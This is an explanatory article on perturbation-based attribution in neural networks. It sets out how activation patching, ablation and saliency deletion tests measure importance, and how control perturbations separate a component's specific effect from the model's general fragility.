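# Separating Importance from Fragility in Perturbation-Based Attribution

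## How perturbation experiments measure importance

Perturbation-based attribution methods are used to find out which parts of a neural network, or of its input, matter for its output. A researcher changes one part, runs the network again and compares the new output with the original. The change is called the perturbation, and the part being changed is called the component. A component may be a patch of pixels, a sentence or a single internal value. If the output changes a lot, researchers usually conclude that the component was important.

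In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a browser tool that lets people without a research background run such experiments. Their example uses Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model with publicly downloadable weights. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model continues with "Rome". They also ran it on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saved the internal value at "Tower" in layer 20. They then replaced the layer 20 value at the end of "Colosseum" in the first run with this saved value. With nothing else changed, the model continued with "Paris".

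One explanation is that the value here identifies the landmark, so the later layers computed with a different building. The other is that the model was easy to disrupt at this point, and almost any foreign value would have displaced "Rome". The new answer supports the first explanation, since arbitrary damage would be unlikely to produce the Eiffel Tower's own city. It does not show how much of the drop in the score for "Rome" would have occurred with any foreign value. Lincroft and colleagues limit their claim to one site and one pair of prompts. Most experiments provide less evidence, because they record only that a score fell. *DECAF* (You, 2026) points out that the size of a response measures how much a model reacted but does not establish what the reaction means.

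### What a network computes

A neural network turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, into scores by passing them through a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. An activation is the number, or vector (a list of numbers), that the network computes at a given place, and it varies with the input.

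The last layer produces one score for each possible output: one per object class in an image classifier, one per vocabulary item in a language model. These scores are the logits. They can take any value, and only the differences between them count. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of output i. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to one. With two candidates, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 88% and 12%, and logits of 12 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities.

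Language models need a few more terms. Nearly all of them are transformers, which first split the text into tokens, whole words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A token's place in the sequence is its token position, and at each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step at layer i as

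r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r is the residual stream, a the output of the layer's attention block and m the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes how much weight to give to its own position and to every earlier one, then adds a transformed mixture of what it finds there to the current position. The MLP works on each position separately, and its hidden units are what people usually mean by the model's neurons. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model on which much of this research runs, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads in all. After the last layer the model converts the residual stream at each position into logits for the token that should come next.

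Because the layers add their outputs to a common sum, a researcher can remove one head's contribution without changing the others in that layer. The code for this is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026) notes in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that zeroing a head-sized slice of the attention block's final output removes part of every head's contribution, because the block has already combined the heads.

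A more basic complication is that later layers compute on the altered sum, so a change at one place spreads to those layers and, through attention, to later positions. The effect on the output therefore depends on both the component and how the rest of the network processes the change.

### Three families of experiment

Saliency methods score each input feature by how much it contributed to the output and, for images, usually display the scores as a heatmap called a saliency map. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes methods that perturb the input from methods that use gradients. Occlusion, the simplest perturbation method, slides a blank patch across the image and records how far the score of the predicted class falls at each position. RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages the results, while LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs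 for many altered copies. Meaningful perturbation, the approach of *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017), looks for the parts of an image that most affect the output score when perturbed. All of these methods run the network many times per image. A gradient method needs far fewer runs because it calculates how fast the output would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. It therefore predicts the effect of a very small perturbation and can be badly wrong about a large one. With both kinds of method, the scores depend on choices that the heatmap does not show, such as what an "absent" feature looks like. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

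Ablation and activation patching do inside the network what occlusion does to an image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the effect of both as

ΔF(o) = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

F is the output of interest, such as the logit of the correct answer, o is the component's normal value, and õ is the replacement value. The "do" marks an intervention, in which the researcher sets the component to the new value and lets the rest of the computation run. In ablation, the replacement value is often zero or an average over many inputs, and it carries no information about the current input. In patching, it is the value the same component took on a different input. The survey then states that a large ΔF in either direction marks the component as critical for the behavior, an inference on which most of this work relies.

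Patching is useful because the second input controls what the experiment tests. The activations on "The Colosseum is in" encode that the text is English, that it is about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component disturbs whichever of these facts it carries. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes the language. Patching can also run in two directions. Noising puts a value from a corrupted prompt into a clean run and shows what is necessary for the behavior. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run and shows what is sufficient to restore it.

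Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose that a component C works only if A and B both deliver the right value. Corrupting A alone breaks C, so noising detects A. Restoring A alone has no effect while B is still corrupted, so denoising doesn't detect it. If either A or B is enough for C, noising detects neither and denoising detects both. A component with a small effect may therefore still do something, and a large effect doesn't prove that a component has a special role. In practice, researchers test many layers, positions and prompts before they draw a conclusion.

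Circuit discovery deals with sets of components. A circuit is a small subset of a model's components, and of the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out a task such as making a verb agree with its subject. Testing every connection by patching is slow in a large model, so search procedures either prune connections step by step or rank them with a gradient approximation first. Two tests follow. In the first the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behavior survives, which measures faithfulness. In the second the researcher ablates the circuit itself and checks whether the behavior disappears, which measures completeness. Arora and colleagues put both on one scale:

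faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen readout, averaged over many inputs, M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every component under study ablated. Completeness uses the same formula, but C is replaced by the model with only the non-circuit part intact. For example, if the readout is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.6 with the circuit alone and 0.4 with the circuit removed, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. The faithfulness test is a much larger perturbation than ablating one head, since it replaces nearly everything in the network at once.

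### The usual readouts

All of these experiments must express a change in the output as a number. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the model's top answer is correct, is the easiest measure to understand and the coarsest, because it changes only when the top answer does. A model that already fails every question cannot score lower, as Huang notes, and one that answers almost all of them correctly can lose much of its confidence before any answer changes. Accuracy can also overstate a component's importance. When many components contribute to an answer, the entire measured effect may be attributed to the one that happens to push the model over the threshold.

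The probability of the correct answer changes smoothly with the logits, but the same change in logits can move it by very different amounts depending on where it starts. With two candidates, raising the correct answer's logit lead by 2 lifts its probability from 27% to 73% if the lead starts at −1, but only from 99.3% to 99.9% if it starts at 5. If a different component caused each increase, an experimenter who looked only at probabilities would judge the first component far more important, although only the starting lead differed. The logarithm of the probability still registers further losses when the probability is low, but it also flattens out once the correct answer is well ahead.

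The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, for example "are" minus "is" after a plural subject. It equals the log-odds between the two answers, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends it in general because anything that raises both answers equally cancels out. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when readouts disagree, partly because it is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so contributions roughly add up. They also warn that it can mislead in denoising experiments, where the corrupted run usually favors the wrong answer strongly. A patch that merely damages the model, and flattens its output towards equal probabilities, shrinks the wrong answer's lead and so improves the logit difference, which makes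 the damage look like recovery. Checking the two answers separately guards against this mistake.

KL divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after the perturbation. For distributions p and q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(i) log(p(i) / q(i))

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. It registers any deviation, including one that makes the model better at the task, and this is useful when a circuit is meant to reproduce the full model, mistakes included. The price is that it also counts changes that have nothing to do with the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness in this way, as the divergence between the full model and the circuit, where zero is the ideal. A faithfulness score therefore means little until one knows which readout lies behind it.

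### Another meaning of "fragile"

Much of the literature on saliency uses the word "fragile" for a property of the explanation. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an interpretation fragile if one can produce a second image that looks the same to a person and receives the same predicted label, but has a substantially different saliency map. They searched for the change to an image that alters the map most while keeping the label the same and changing no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. They explain that the gradient is perpendicular to the contours of the network's loss, so a tiny step can change its direction substantially where those contours bend sharply.

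This remains the common usage. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) reports that existing work defines an attribution as robust if a small change to the input does not substantially change the explanation, but challenges that definition. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) treats the fragility of gradient-based maps as well documented.

The doubt about the Colosseum patch is different. In the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues, the saliency map changes while the prediction stays the same. In the patching case, the prediction itself changes, and the question is whether the component or the model's general instability at that point caused the change. A saliency map could pass every test of robustness to tiny input changes and still mislead in this second way. For instance, it might mark a patch of sky as important in an image where covering any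 patch would have changed the label.

Two recent papers extend the meaning of "fragility" further. One, by You, compares pairs of inputs that differ in one factor while revealing both inputs step by step. It uses "fragility" only for differences in output that appear during this process but almost disappear once both inputs are fully revealed. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) applies the word to the measurement of importance, whose results can vary with which tokens the researcher scores and whether they ablate neurons singly or in groups.

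## Importance and fragility defined

To check whether the Colosseum patch did more than disturb an unstable model, an experimenter can apply other perturbations at the same point and compare their effects with the patch's. Researchers make this comparison in several ways that can give different answers from the same data, so the quantities need exact definitions.

### Raw effect, controls and fragility

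A moment is the place in a run where the experimenter applies a perturbation or reads its effect: a token position, a time step or one particular input. Let M be the readout. The raw effect of component c at moment t is

E(c, t) = M(normal run) − M(run with c perturbed at t)

This is ΔF with the sign reversed, so a positive effect means the perturbation lowered the readout. The sign convention varies, sometimes within one paper. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which tests single neurons in medical language models, subtracts in this order for its main readout but in the opposite order for accuracy, and warns readers about the difference.

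The main readout in that paper is the margin, the logit difference between the correct answer and a rival. The rival is chosen once per question, on the unmodified model, and stays the same for every intervention. If each run had its own rival, two effects on the same question could refer to different pairs of answers, and the margin would have a kink wherever one rival overtook another.

The raw effect depends heavily on t. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) studied this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Noël removed one direction at a time, at up to six token positions each, and recorded how far the output distribution moved. Differences between positions for the same direction made up 67.4% of the variance. Place in the text and the activation's strength and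 rank together explained only 0.5% of these differences, so experimenters have to measure the effect at the t they are interested in, rather than correct for position with a simple formula.

To measure fragility, the experimenter applies K control perturbations at the same moment. Each one matches the tested perturbation in size, place and kind but does not target the component. Their effects e₁, …, e_K estimate the null distribution, the spread of effects to expect if the component were nothing special. Fragility is the mean of these effects:

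F(t) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K) / K

The standard deviation of the controls, s(t), measures how much they differ from one another. Deciding what counts as a fair control is difficult, and a random direction of equal length is only one candidate.

Fragility is often well above zero. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) examines steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behavior, in this case to shift it from Chinese to English or back. The chosen vectors worked better than random vectors of the same length in every comparison, but the random vectors also shifted some of the larger Qwen models substantially towards English. The paper concludes that specificity is relative to a model's "background sensitivity to perturbation".

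### Four corrected scores

There are four common ways to compare the raw effect with the controls.

| Score | Formula | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | E − F | Effect beyond that of the average control, in the units of the readout |
| Ratio | E / F | Effect as a multiple of the average control's |
| z-score | (E − F) / s | Distance from the average control, in standard deviations |
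| Percentile rank | Share of controls with an effect below E | Position among the controls |

The difference is the specific effect. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) uses it for networks that predict how objects move, and notes that a positive raw effect without a positive difference may reflect only general sensitivity to perturbation. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, use it for multiple-choice questions. They subtract the effect of random vectors of equal length separately under each way of labeling the answers, since any disturbance may have a larger effect under one labeling than another.

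The percentile rank leads directly to a p-value, the probability of an effect at least this large if the component were one more draw from the controls. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, calculate it as

p = (1 + number of controls with an effect of at least E) / (K + 1)

The added ones count the tested component among the draws, so p can never be zero.

Some researchers use the same measurements to discard fragile moments altogether. *Prune to Probe* (2026) presents a method for deciding when a reasoning model can stop. The method switches off selected neurons and measures how far the margin for stopping moves. It rejects any moment at which random interventions already move that margin substantially, even if the selected neurons move it much further. This discards some moments where the selected neurons may really be special, but researchers never have to interpret a small gap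 between two large, noisy effects.

### The first-order case

For very small perturbations a network behaves almost linearly, and there the relation between importance and fragility is simple. Let h be the internal vector at the chosen moment, a list of n numbers, and let d be the perturbation added to it. The gradient g points in the direction in which the readout rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. Then

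M(h + d) − M(h) ≈ g·d = |g| |d| cos(g, d)

The length of the gradient g is the gain of the moment, which multiplies the effect of every perturbation applied there. The length of d is the size of the perturbation. Only the cosine, which measures how well the perturbation lines up with the gradient, depends on the direction the experimenter chose.

Now let u be a vector of the same length as d that points in a random direction. Turn the coordinate axes so that the first one lies along g. The effect of u is then |g| times its first coordinate, u₁. The squares of all n coordinates add up to |d|², and no axis has an advantage over the others, so each square averages |d|²/n. It follows that

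average of (g·u)² = |g|² |d|² / n

Dividing the squared effect of the tested perturbation by this average gives

(g·d)² / (|g|² |d|² / n) = n cos²(g, d)

The gain and the size cancel, so the ratio depends only on alignment. A component at a very sensitive moment and one at a very stable moment get the same ratio if they are equally aligned with the gradient.

In a large model, modest alignment is enough to produce a large ratio. The internal vectors of Qwen3-14B have n = 5,120 entries. Random directions in that space are almost perpendicular to any given vector, with cosines that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.0140. Luo and colleagues drew 320 random directions for this model, and the cosines between those directions and the tested steering vector had a standard deviation of 0.0141. A perturbation with a cosine of 0.1 therefore has a squared effect about 51 times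 the random average, which makes its effect about seven times the typical random one.

The same factor appears earlier in *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), which calculates how far an input must move before an image classifier changes its label. For a linear classifier with n input values, a step in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the shortest step that changes the label. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the factor is about 388. The paper proves a similar bound for curved decision boundaries if the curvature is small enough.

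An experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that alignment can account for most of an effect in practice too. They split a steering vector into a part that lies in the space of the gradients of answer-logit differences and a remainder. The aligned part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the original answer identifiers.

Other normalizations remove less. Dividing by the length of the perturbation leaves |g| cos(g, d), so the score still includes the gain. This division can still reverse a comparison. Noël compared the most rarely active directions of a trained dictionary with matched directions from a partly random one. The ratio of the trained directions' effect to that of the matched directions was 0.683 without normalization and 1.687 after dividing by perturbation length, and both differences were statistically significant. The division may not have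 fully removed the influence of length, because Noël measured effects with KL divergence, which grows with the square of the length for small perturbations.

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) divides the average squared effect by twice the variance of the model's margin across prompts. This puts all components on a common scale, but the divisor is the same for every prompt, so a prompt on which every component has a large effect still inflates the average.

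Luo and colleagues change the controls instead. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so they scale every vector until it changes the output distribution on unrelated prompts by about the same KL divergence. In the small-step case, once this total disturbance is fixed, only alignment with the behavior of interest can vary.

If the gain doubles, the effects of the component and of the controls both double, and so does the difference score. The ratio, the z-score and the percentile rank stay the same, as long as the experimenter uses the absolute size of the effects.

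### Where the linear approximation fails

Many interventions are too large for this approximation. Removing a component or swapping in a value from another prompt can move an activation a long way, and the gradient may change along that path. The next term of the expansion describes the change:

M(h + d) − M(h) = g·d + ½ dᵀHd + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the readout curves. The remainder grows with the cube of the perturbation's length. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measures how much these terms matter for attribution patching, a method that estimates patching effects from the gradient alone. For the five components with the largest true effects in each of fourteen combinations of model and task, the average error varied from about 7% to 69% of the range of true effects.

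They also propose a warning sign, the size of the curvature term relative to the gradient estimate:

½ |dᵀHd| / |g·d|

Values well below 1 suggest that the estimate is sound, and values near 1 mean that curvature could change its size or even its sign. One attention head in GPT-2 small scored 1.32. It ranked 7th by its true effect on a name-completion task but only 27th by the gradient estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. The warning sign is a ratio, so it also becomes large when g·d is close to zero and the absolute error is harmless. At a threshold of 0.3 on Pythia-410M, it caught 89% of the badly wrong estimates, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were badly wrong.

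Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the perturbed component, so inspecting that component does not reveal the problem. Zhang and Wang found that curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe two ways in which the gradient estimate misses important components. An attention weight may be saturated, meaning it sits on a flat part of the softmax where the gradient is nearly zero, although a large change would move it. Or a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers may have opposite signs, so a small error in estimating one can make the estimated sum far too small.

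Curvature also affects the controls. Under the linear approximation, a random vector and its exact reverse have opposite effects, so the signed effects of random controls average zero. The curvature term keeps its sign when the vector is reversed, so it can make the average nonzero. Luo and colleagues found that 320 random directions raised a score for truthful answers by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the 4.23 increase from their steering vector. The steering vector itself behaved more linearly: its exact reverse changed the score by −3.90, where perfect linearity would give −4.23. Testing the reverse takes one extra run and is a useful check on any direction.

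### Two moments compared

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, so a margin of m logits gives the leading answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). At moment A the margin is 0.5. Removing the component lowers it by 1.0, and so does the average control. At moment B the margin is 4. Removing the component lowers it by 3.0, and the average control lowers it by 0.5.

At A, the removal lowers the probability by 0.245, from 0.622 to 0.378. At B, it lowers the probability by 0.251, from 0.982 to 0.731. From these raw effects alone, an experimenter would call the component equally important at both moments. However, a control of average strength lowers the probability by 0.245 at A and only 0.011 at B. The excess over control is therefore 0 at A and about 0.24 at B.

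The z-score and the percentile rank also depend on the spread of the control effects. If the control effects on the margin are normally distributed with standard deviations of 0.5 at A and 0.25 at B, half the mean in each case, the scores are as follows.

| | A, logits | A, probability | B, logits | B, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw effect | 1.0 | 0.245 | 3.0 | 0.251 |
| Fragility | 1.0 | 0.238 | 0.5 | 0.012 |
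| Difference | 0 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.24 |
| Ratio | 1.0 | 1.03 | 6.0 | 21 |
| z-score | 0 | 0.06 | 10 | 32 |
| Percentile rank | 50 | 50 | about 100 | about 100 |

Fragility measured in probability is the average drop across many controls. Because softmax is nonlinear, this differs slightly from the drop an average control would cause.

All four scores separate the two moments, but by different amounts. For the same runs at B, the ratio is 6 in logits and 21 in probability, and the z-score is 10 in logits and 32 in probability. Only the percentile rank is the same in both readouts, because at a given moment a larger fall in the margin always means a larger fall in probability, so the order of the effects cannot change.

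The example combines two sources of fragility. The first is the slope of the softmax, p(1 − p), which is 0.235 at A, where the two answers are almost tied, and 0.018 at B. A small loss of margin therefore lowers the probability about thirteen times as much at A as at B, whatever happens inside the network. The second is internal gain, since the average control moves the margin by 1.0 at A and 0.5 at B. Even if it moved the margin by 1.0 at B, the probability there would fall by 0.029, about an eighth of the fall at A.

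Switching the readout from probability to logits removes the first source but does not reduce the second, because the layers between the perturbation and the logits have already amplified the disturbance. At A, the component's measured effect on the logits is still 1.0, and only the controls show that an average perturbation has the same effect.

The choice of readout affects published results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. When the corrupted run used a different prompt, the ratio for the effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 with probability as the readout and 1.22 with the logit difference. When the corrupted run used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

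### How each score can mislead

The ratio becomes unstable when the controls have almost no effect. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124 and one set of controls averaged 0.001. If the controls had averaged 0.002, the ratio would have fallen from 124 to 62, but the difference only from 0.123 to 0.122. Huang's ablations of five attention heads in GPT-2 small show a milder case. Removing the heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412. Removing random sets of heads lowered it by an average of 0.029, or 0.051 when the sets came from the same layers as the five heads. Depending on the controls, the ratio is 14 or 8 and the difference is 0.383 or 0.361.

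Using few controls makes this worse. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) switched off 140 channels of an image network and compared the result with switching off 500 random sets of the same size. The random sets reduced the measured response to an illusion by 4.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 12.6%. The uncertainty of that average is about 0.6 percentage points with 500 controls, but would be 2.8 points with 20. One sample of 20 might well average 2% and another 7.5%, which would change the ratio by a factor of nearly four.

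A z-score can be reliably converted to a probability only if the null distribution is roughly normal. Suppose that 95 of 100 controls lower the margin by 0.1 and the other five disrupt something vital and lower it by 4. The mean is 0.295 and the standard deviation is 0.85. A component that lowers the margin by 3 has a z-score of 3.2, which a normal distribution would exceed less than once in a thousand draws. But five of the 100 controls lower the margin by more than the component does, and the p-value is 0.06. The illusion study has a milder version of this problem. Its z-score of 2.70 would correspond to a probability of 0.0035 under a normal distribution, but the paper reports 0.008 from counting the controls. The standard deviation is also hard to estimate from few controls. An estimate from five, the number that Gao and colleagues average in their main results, is typically off by about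 a third.

The percentile rank does not assume normality, but it stops rising once the component beats every control. At moment B, a removal that lowered the margin by 30 would get the same rank as one that lowered it by 3. The number of controls also limits how small the p-value can be. Luo and colleagues first ran 100 controls of each of three kinds. After correction for three tests, even a component that beat all of them could not get a p-value below 0.03, and their threshold was 0.01, so they increased the number to 320. *How Far Can You Steer?* drew only 20 random directions per comparison, so it reports the share of steering vectors above the 97.5th percentile as a description and does not claim statistical significance.

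Every score becomes less informative when the readout reaches a limit. Suppose that at moment A the removal lowered the margin by 6 logits and the average control lowered it by 4. Both would push the probability close to zero, a drop of 0.618 for the removal and 0.593 for the control. The difference between the drops is then only 0.025 and their ratio 1.04, although the removal lowered the margin by 2 logits more.

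The difference and the ratio can both fail when control effects have mixed signs. If half the controls raise the margin by 2 and the other half lower it by 2, their signed average is zero, which wrongly implies that the moment is not fragile. A component that lowers the margin by 2 then gets a difference of 2 and an infinite ratio, even though half the controls had the same effect. With absolute values, fragility is 2 and the difference is 0. The signed z-score is less vulnerable because it divides by the spread of the controls, which gives 1 here. This case matters in practice because the linear approximation predicts a signed average of zero for random directions, however high the gain is. Experimenters should therefore use absolute or squared values for both the component and the controls.

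Averaging over prompts creates the same problem again, because a component that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half may seem to do nothing. To avoid this, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each gradient estimate before averaging, but the score then no longer distinguishes help from harm. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore recommend a signed analysis alongside the unsigned one whenever a perturbation has two opposite versions, such as changing "he" to "she" and "she" to "he". Their framework revealed a clear gender bias when they applied it to a task in which a model guesses people's occupations from short biographies.

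### Two questions

The raw effect shows whether changing a component at a given moment would change the outcome, while the specific effect shows whether the component is special there compared with an average control. In the example, removing the component at moment A turns a margin of 0.5 into −0.5, so the model gives the other answer, but an average control would also have changed it. At moment B, removing the component does six times the damage of an average control, but the model keeps its original answer with a margin of 1. Accuracy would register an effect only at A, and so would rank the two moments in the wrong order for finding where the component does something special.

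Whether deleting part of a model changes its output is a legitimate question on its own. Someone deleting parts to make the model cheaper to run needs to know whether the output will stay the same, but doesn't need to know whether other deletions would be just as harmful. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) builds this question into its definition of importance. It splits a network's weights into simple pieces and calls a piece unimportant on a given input to the extent that it can be removed without changing the output. The definition doesn't compare this effect with that of other deletions, so a piece can count as important on an input just because the model was nearly tied between two outputs.

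Claims about what a component is for usually depend on whether perturbing it has a larger effect than a comparable control perturbation. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. For those patients, the edit did change the diagnosis or treatment the model chose. But when the researchers reworded a sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1% of the questions, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that the model was especially sensitive to gender. It also does not prove that gender played no part in the 14.9%. A component can be important when many other things are important too, and subtracting the control effect may then remove some real importance along with the fragility.

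## Saliency maps: lost information and unnatural inputs

Harmless edits can change the output of image networks as well as language models, and this affects the standard way of checking a saliency map. Nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relies on, so researchers have no correct map to compare with. They usually test a map by removing the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how much worse the network performs, which is itself a perturbation experiment.

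### The deletion test

In a deletion test, researchers compute a saliency map for every image in a test set and sort each image's pixels by score. They replace, for example, the top 10% with a supposedly neutral value such as black, run the network on the altered images and record its accuracy. They repeat this for the top 20%, the top 30% and so on, and plot accuracy against the share of pixels masked. They treat a steep fall in accuracy as evidence in favor of the map, and measure the fall by the area above the curve.

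An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels from most to least important, so a good map should make the score rise quickly. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) notes in an overview of such tests that inserting the most important pixels first is equivalent to deleting the least important first. Many researchers therefore run deletion in both orders: accuracy should drop quickly when the most important pixels are masked first and hardly drop when the least important are masked first.

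*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* found that researchers calculate these scores inconsistently, which can significantly change the results, and concluded that rankings of saliency methods based on them can be untrustworthy. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency mAP Comparison* showed that even arguably neutral replacement images affect both the saliency maps and their evaluation.

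A more serious problem is that accuracy can fall for two reasons. If a researcher blacks out a dog's head, the network loses the evidence that the head provided. The blacked-out image is also unlike any in the training data, and the network may misclassify it because of the black patch itself. Black can even add evidence. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that distinguishes black cats from white ones. Painting part of a black cat black removes nothing that identifies it and may make the network more confident.

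Masking pixels in random order gives an estimate of how much a mask lowers accuracy without help from a saliency map. In *AIM*, Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) masked 5% to 50% of the pixels in images from three datasets and averaged the accuracy loss, as a share of the loss from masking the whole image. Blacking out pixels in random order scored 0.763. Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights broad regions using the gradients of a late layer, scored 0.762, so on this measure alone its ranking looks no better than random.

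The area between the most-important-first deletion curve and the reverse-order curve was 0.555 for Grad-CAM and −0.001 for the random order, so Grad-CAM did identify pixels that the networks could do without. The most-important-first curve alone showed no advantage over the random order because black pixels did so much damage wherever they fell.

### Splitting the accuracy loss

In *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2022) tried to measure how much of the loss each cause accounts for. They tested ResNet-50, an image classifier, on labeled photographs from ImageNet. To mask a pixel, they replaced it with the corresponding pixel from a blurred copy of the image. A stronger blur removes more information but looks less natural. They chose a blur radius of 14 so that accuracy would drop to zero when the whole image was blurred.

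Let F be the area above the accuracy curve when the most important pixels go first, up to a share n of the image, and let U be the same area when the least important go first. (F is an area here, not the fragility F(t) of the previous section.) Brocki and Chung write

F = F_I + F_A

U = U_I + U_A

where I marks the loss from removed information and A marks the loss from artifacts, which covers everything else. An experiment yields only F and U, so they look for an upper limit on F_A.

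They begin with U. If removing information never raises accuracy, U_I cannot be negative, so U_A is at most U. If artifacts depended only on how many pixels a mask covers, F_A would equal U_A, and U would be the limit they want on F_A. But the most important pixels may form compact clumps while the least important ones are scattered, and one pattern may disturb the network more than the other.

To estimate that difference, they mask each image according to the saliency map of a different, randomly chosen image. They also shift the borrowed mask by 10 to 100 pixels horizontally and vertically, because objects in ImageNet tend to be in the center and an unshifted mask would often cover the object anyway. Call the resulting areas Fˢ and Uˢ. A borrowed map contains no information about which pixels matter in the new image, so its top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels should remove about equal amounts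 of information. Those losses cancel in the difference:

Fˢ − Uˢ ≈ F_Aˢ − U_Aˢ

Brocki and Chung then assume that a mask causes the same artifacts, on average, on a borrowed image as on its own. This gives F_A − U_A ≈ Fˢ − Uˢ, and since U_A is at most U,

F_A ≤ δ = U + (Fˢ − Uˢ)

F − δ ≤ F_I ≤ F

In the final calculation, they take U and Uˢ from the same saliency method for every comparison. They choose the method with the smallest U because it gives the tightest limit. They also set Fˢ − Uˢ to zero when it is negative, which makes the limit more cautious.

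They compared four gradient methods with a random ranking. The vanilla gradient is the gradient of the class score. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and squared SmoothGrad squares the gradients before averaging. The results for masks of up to 40% of the pixels (n = 0.4), multiplied by 100, were as follows.

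| Ranking | F | δ | Interval for F_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 17.3 | 1.0 | 16.3 to 17.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 16.8 | 1.0 | 15.8 to 16.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.8 | 1.6 | 13.2 to 14.8 |
| Vanilla gradient | 12.6 | 1.7 | 10.9 to 12.6 |
| Random | 8.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 to 8.1 |

An area of 17.3 over 40% of the pixels corresponds to an average accuracy loss of about 43 percentage points. By this estimate, artifacts cause at most 6% of the loss for SmoothGrad, 13% for the vanilla gradient and 37% for the random order. Only the two SmoothGrad variants have overlapping intervals, so the rest of the ranking holds if the assumptions are correct. At n = 0.2, SmoothGrad alone ranked first.

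Even if the artifact is small, much of the loss may not be specific to the map, because any mask that covers up to 40% of an image removes some useful information, and F_I includes that loss. The borrowed masks are the better control for this, since they match the tested masks in size and shape, though not in position. Their effect can be calculated from the table. Borrowing and shifting a random mask gives another random mask, so Fˢ for the random order should be about 8.1. With a δ of 3.0, this makes Uˢ − U 5.1. Substituting this into the formula for δ gives an Fˢ of 6.8 for the vanilla gradient, 6.7 for Integrated Gradients and at most 6.1 for the two SmoothGrad variants.

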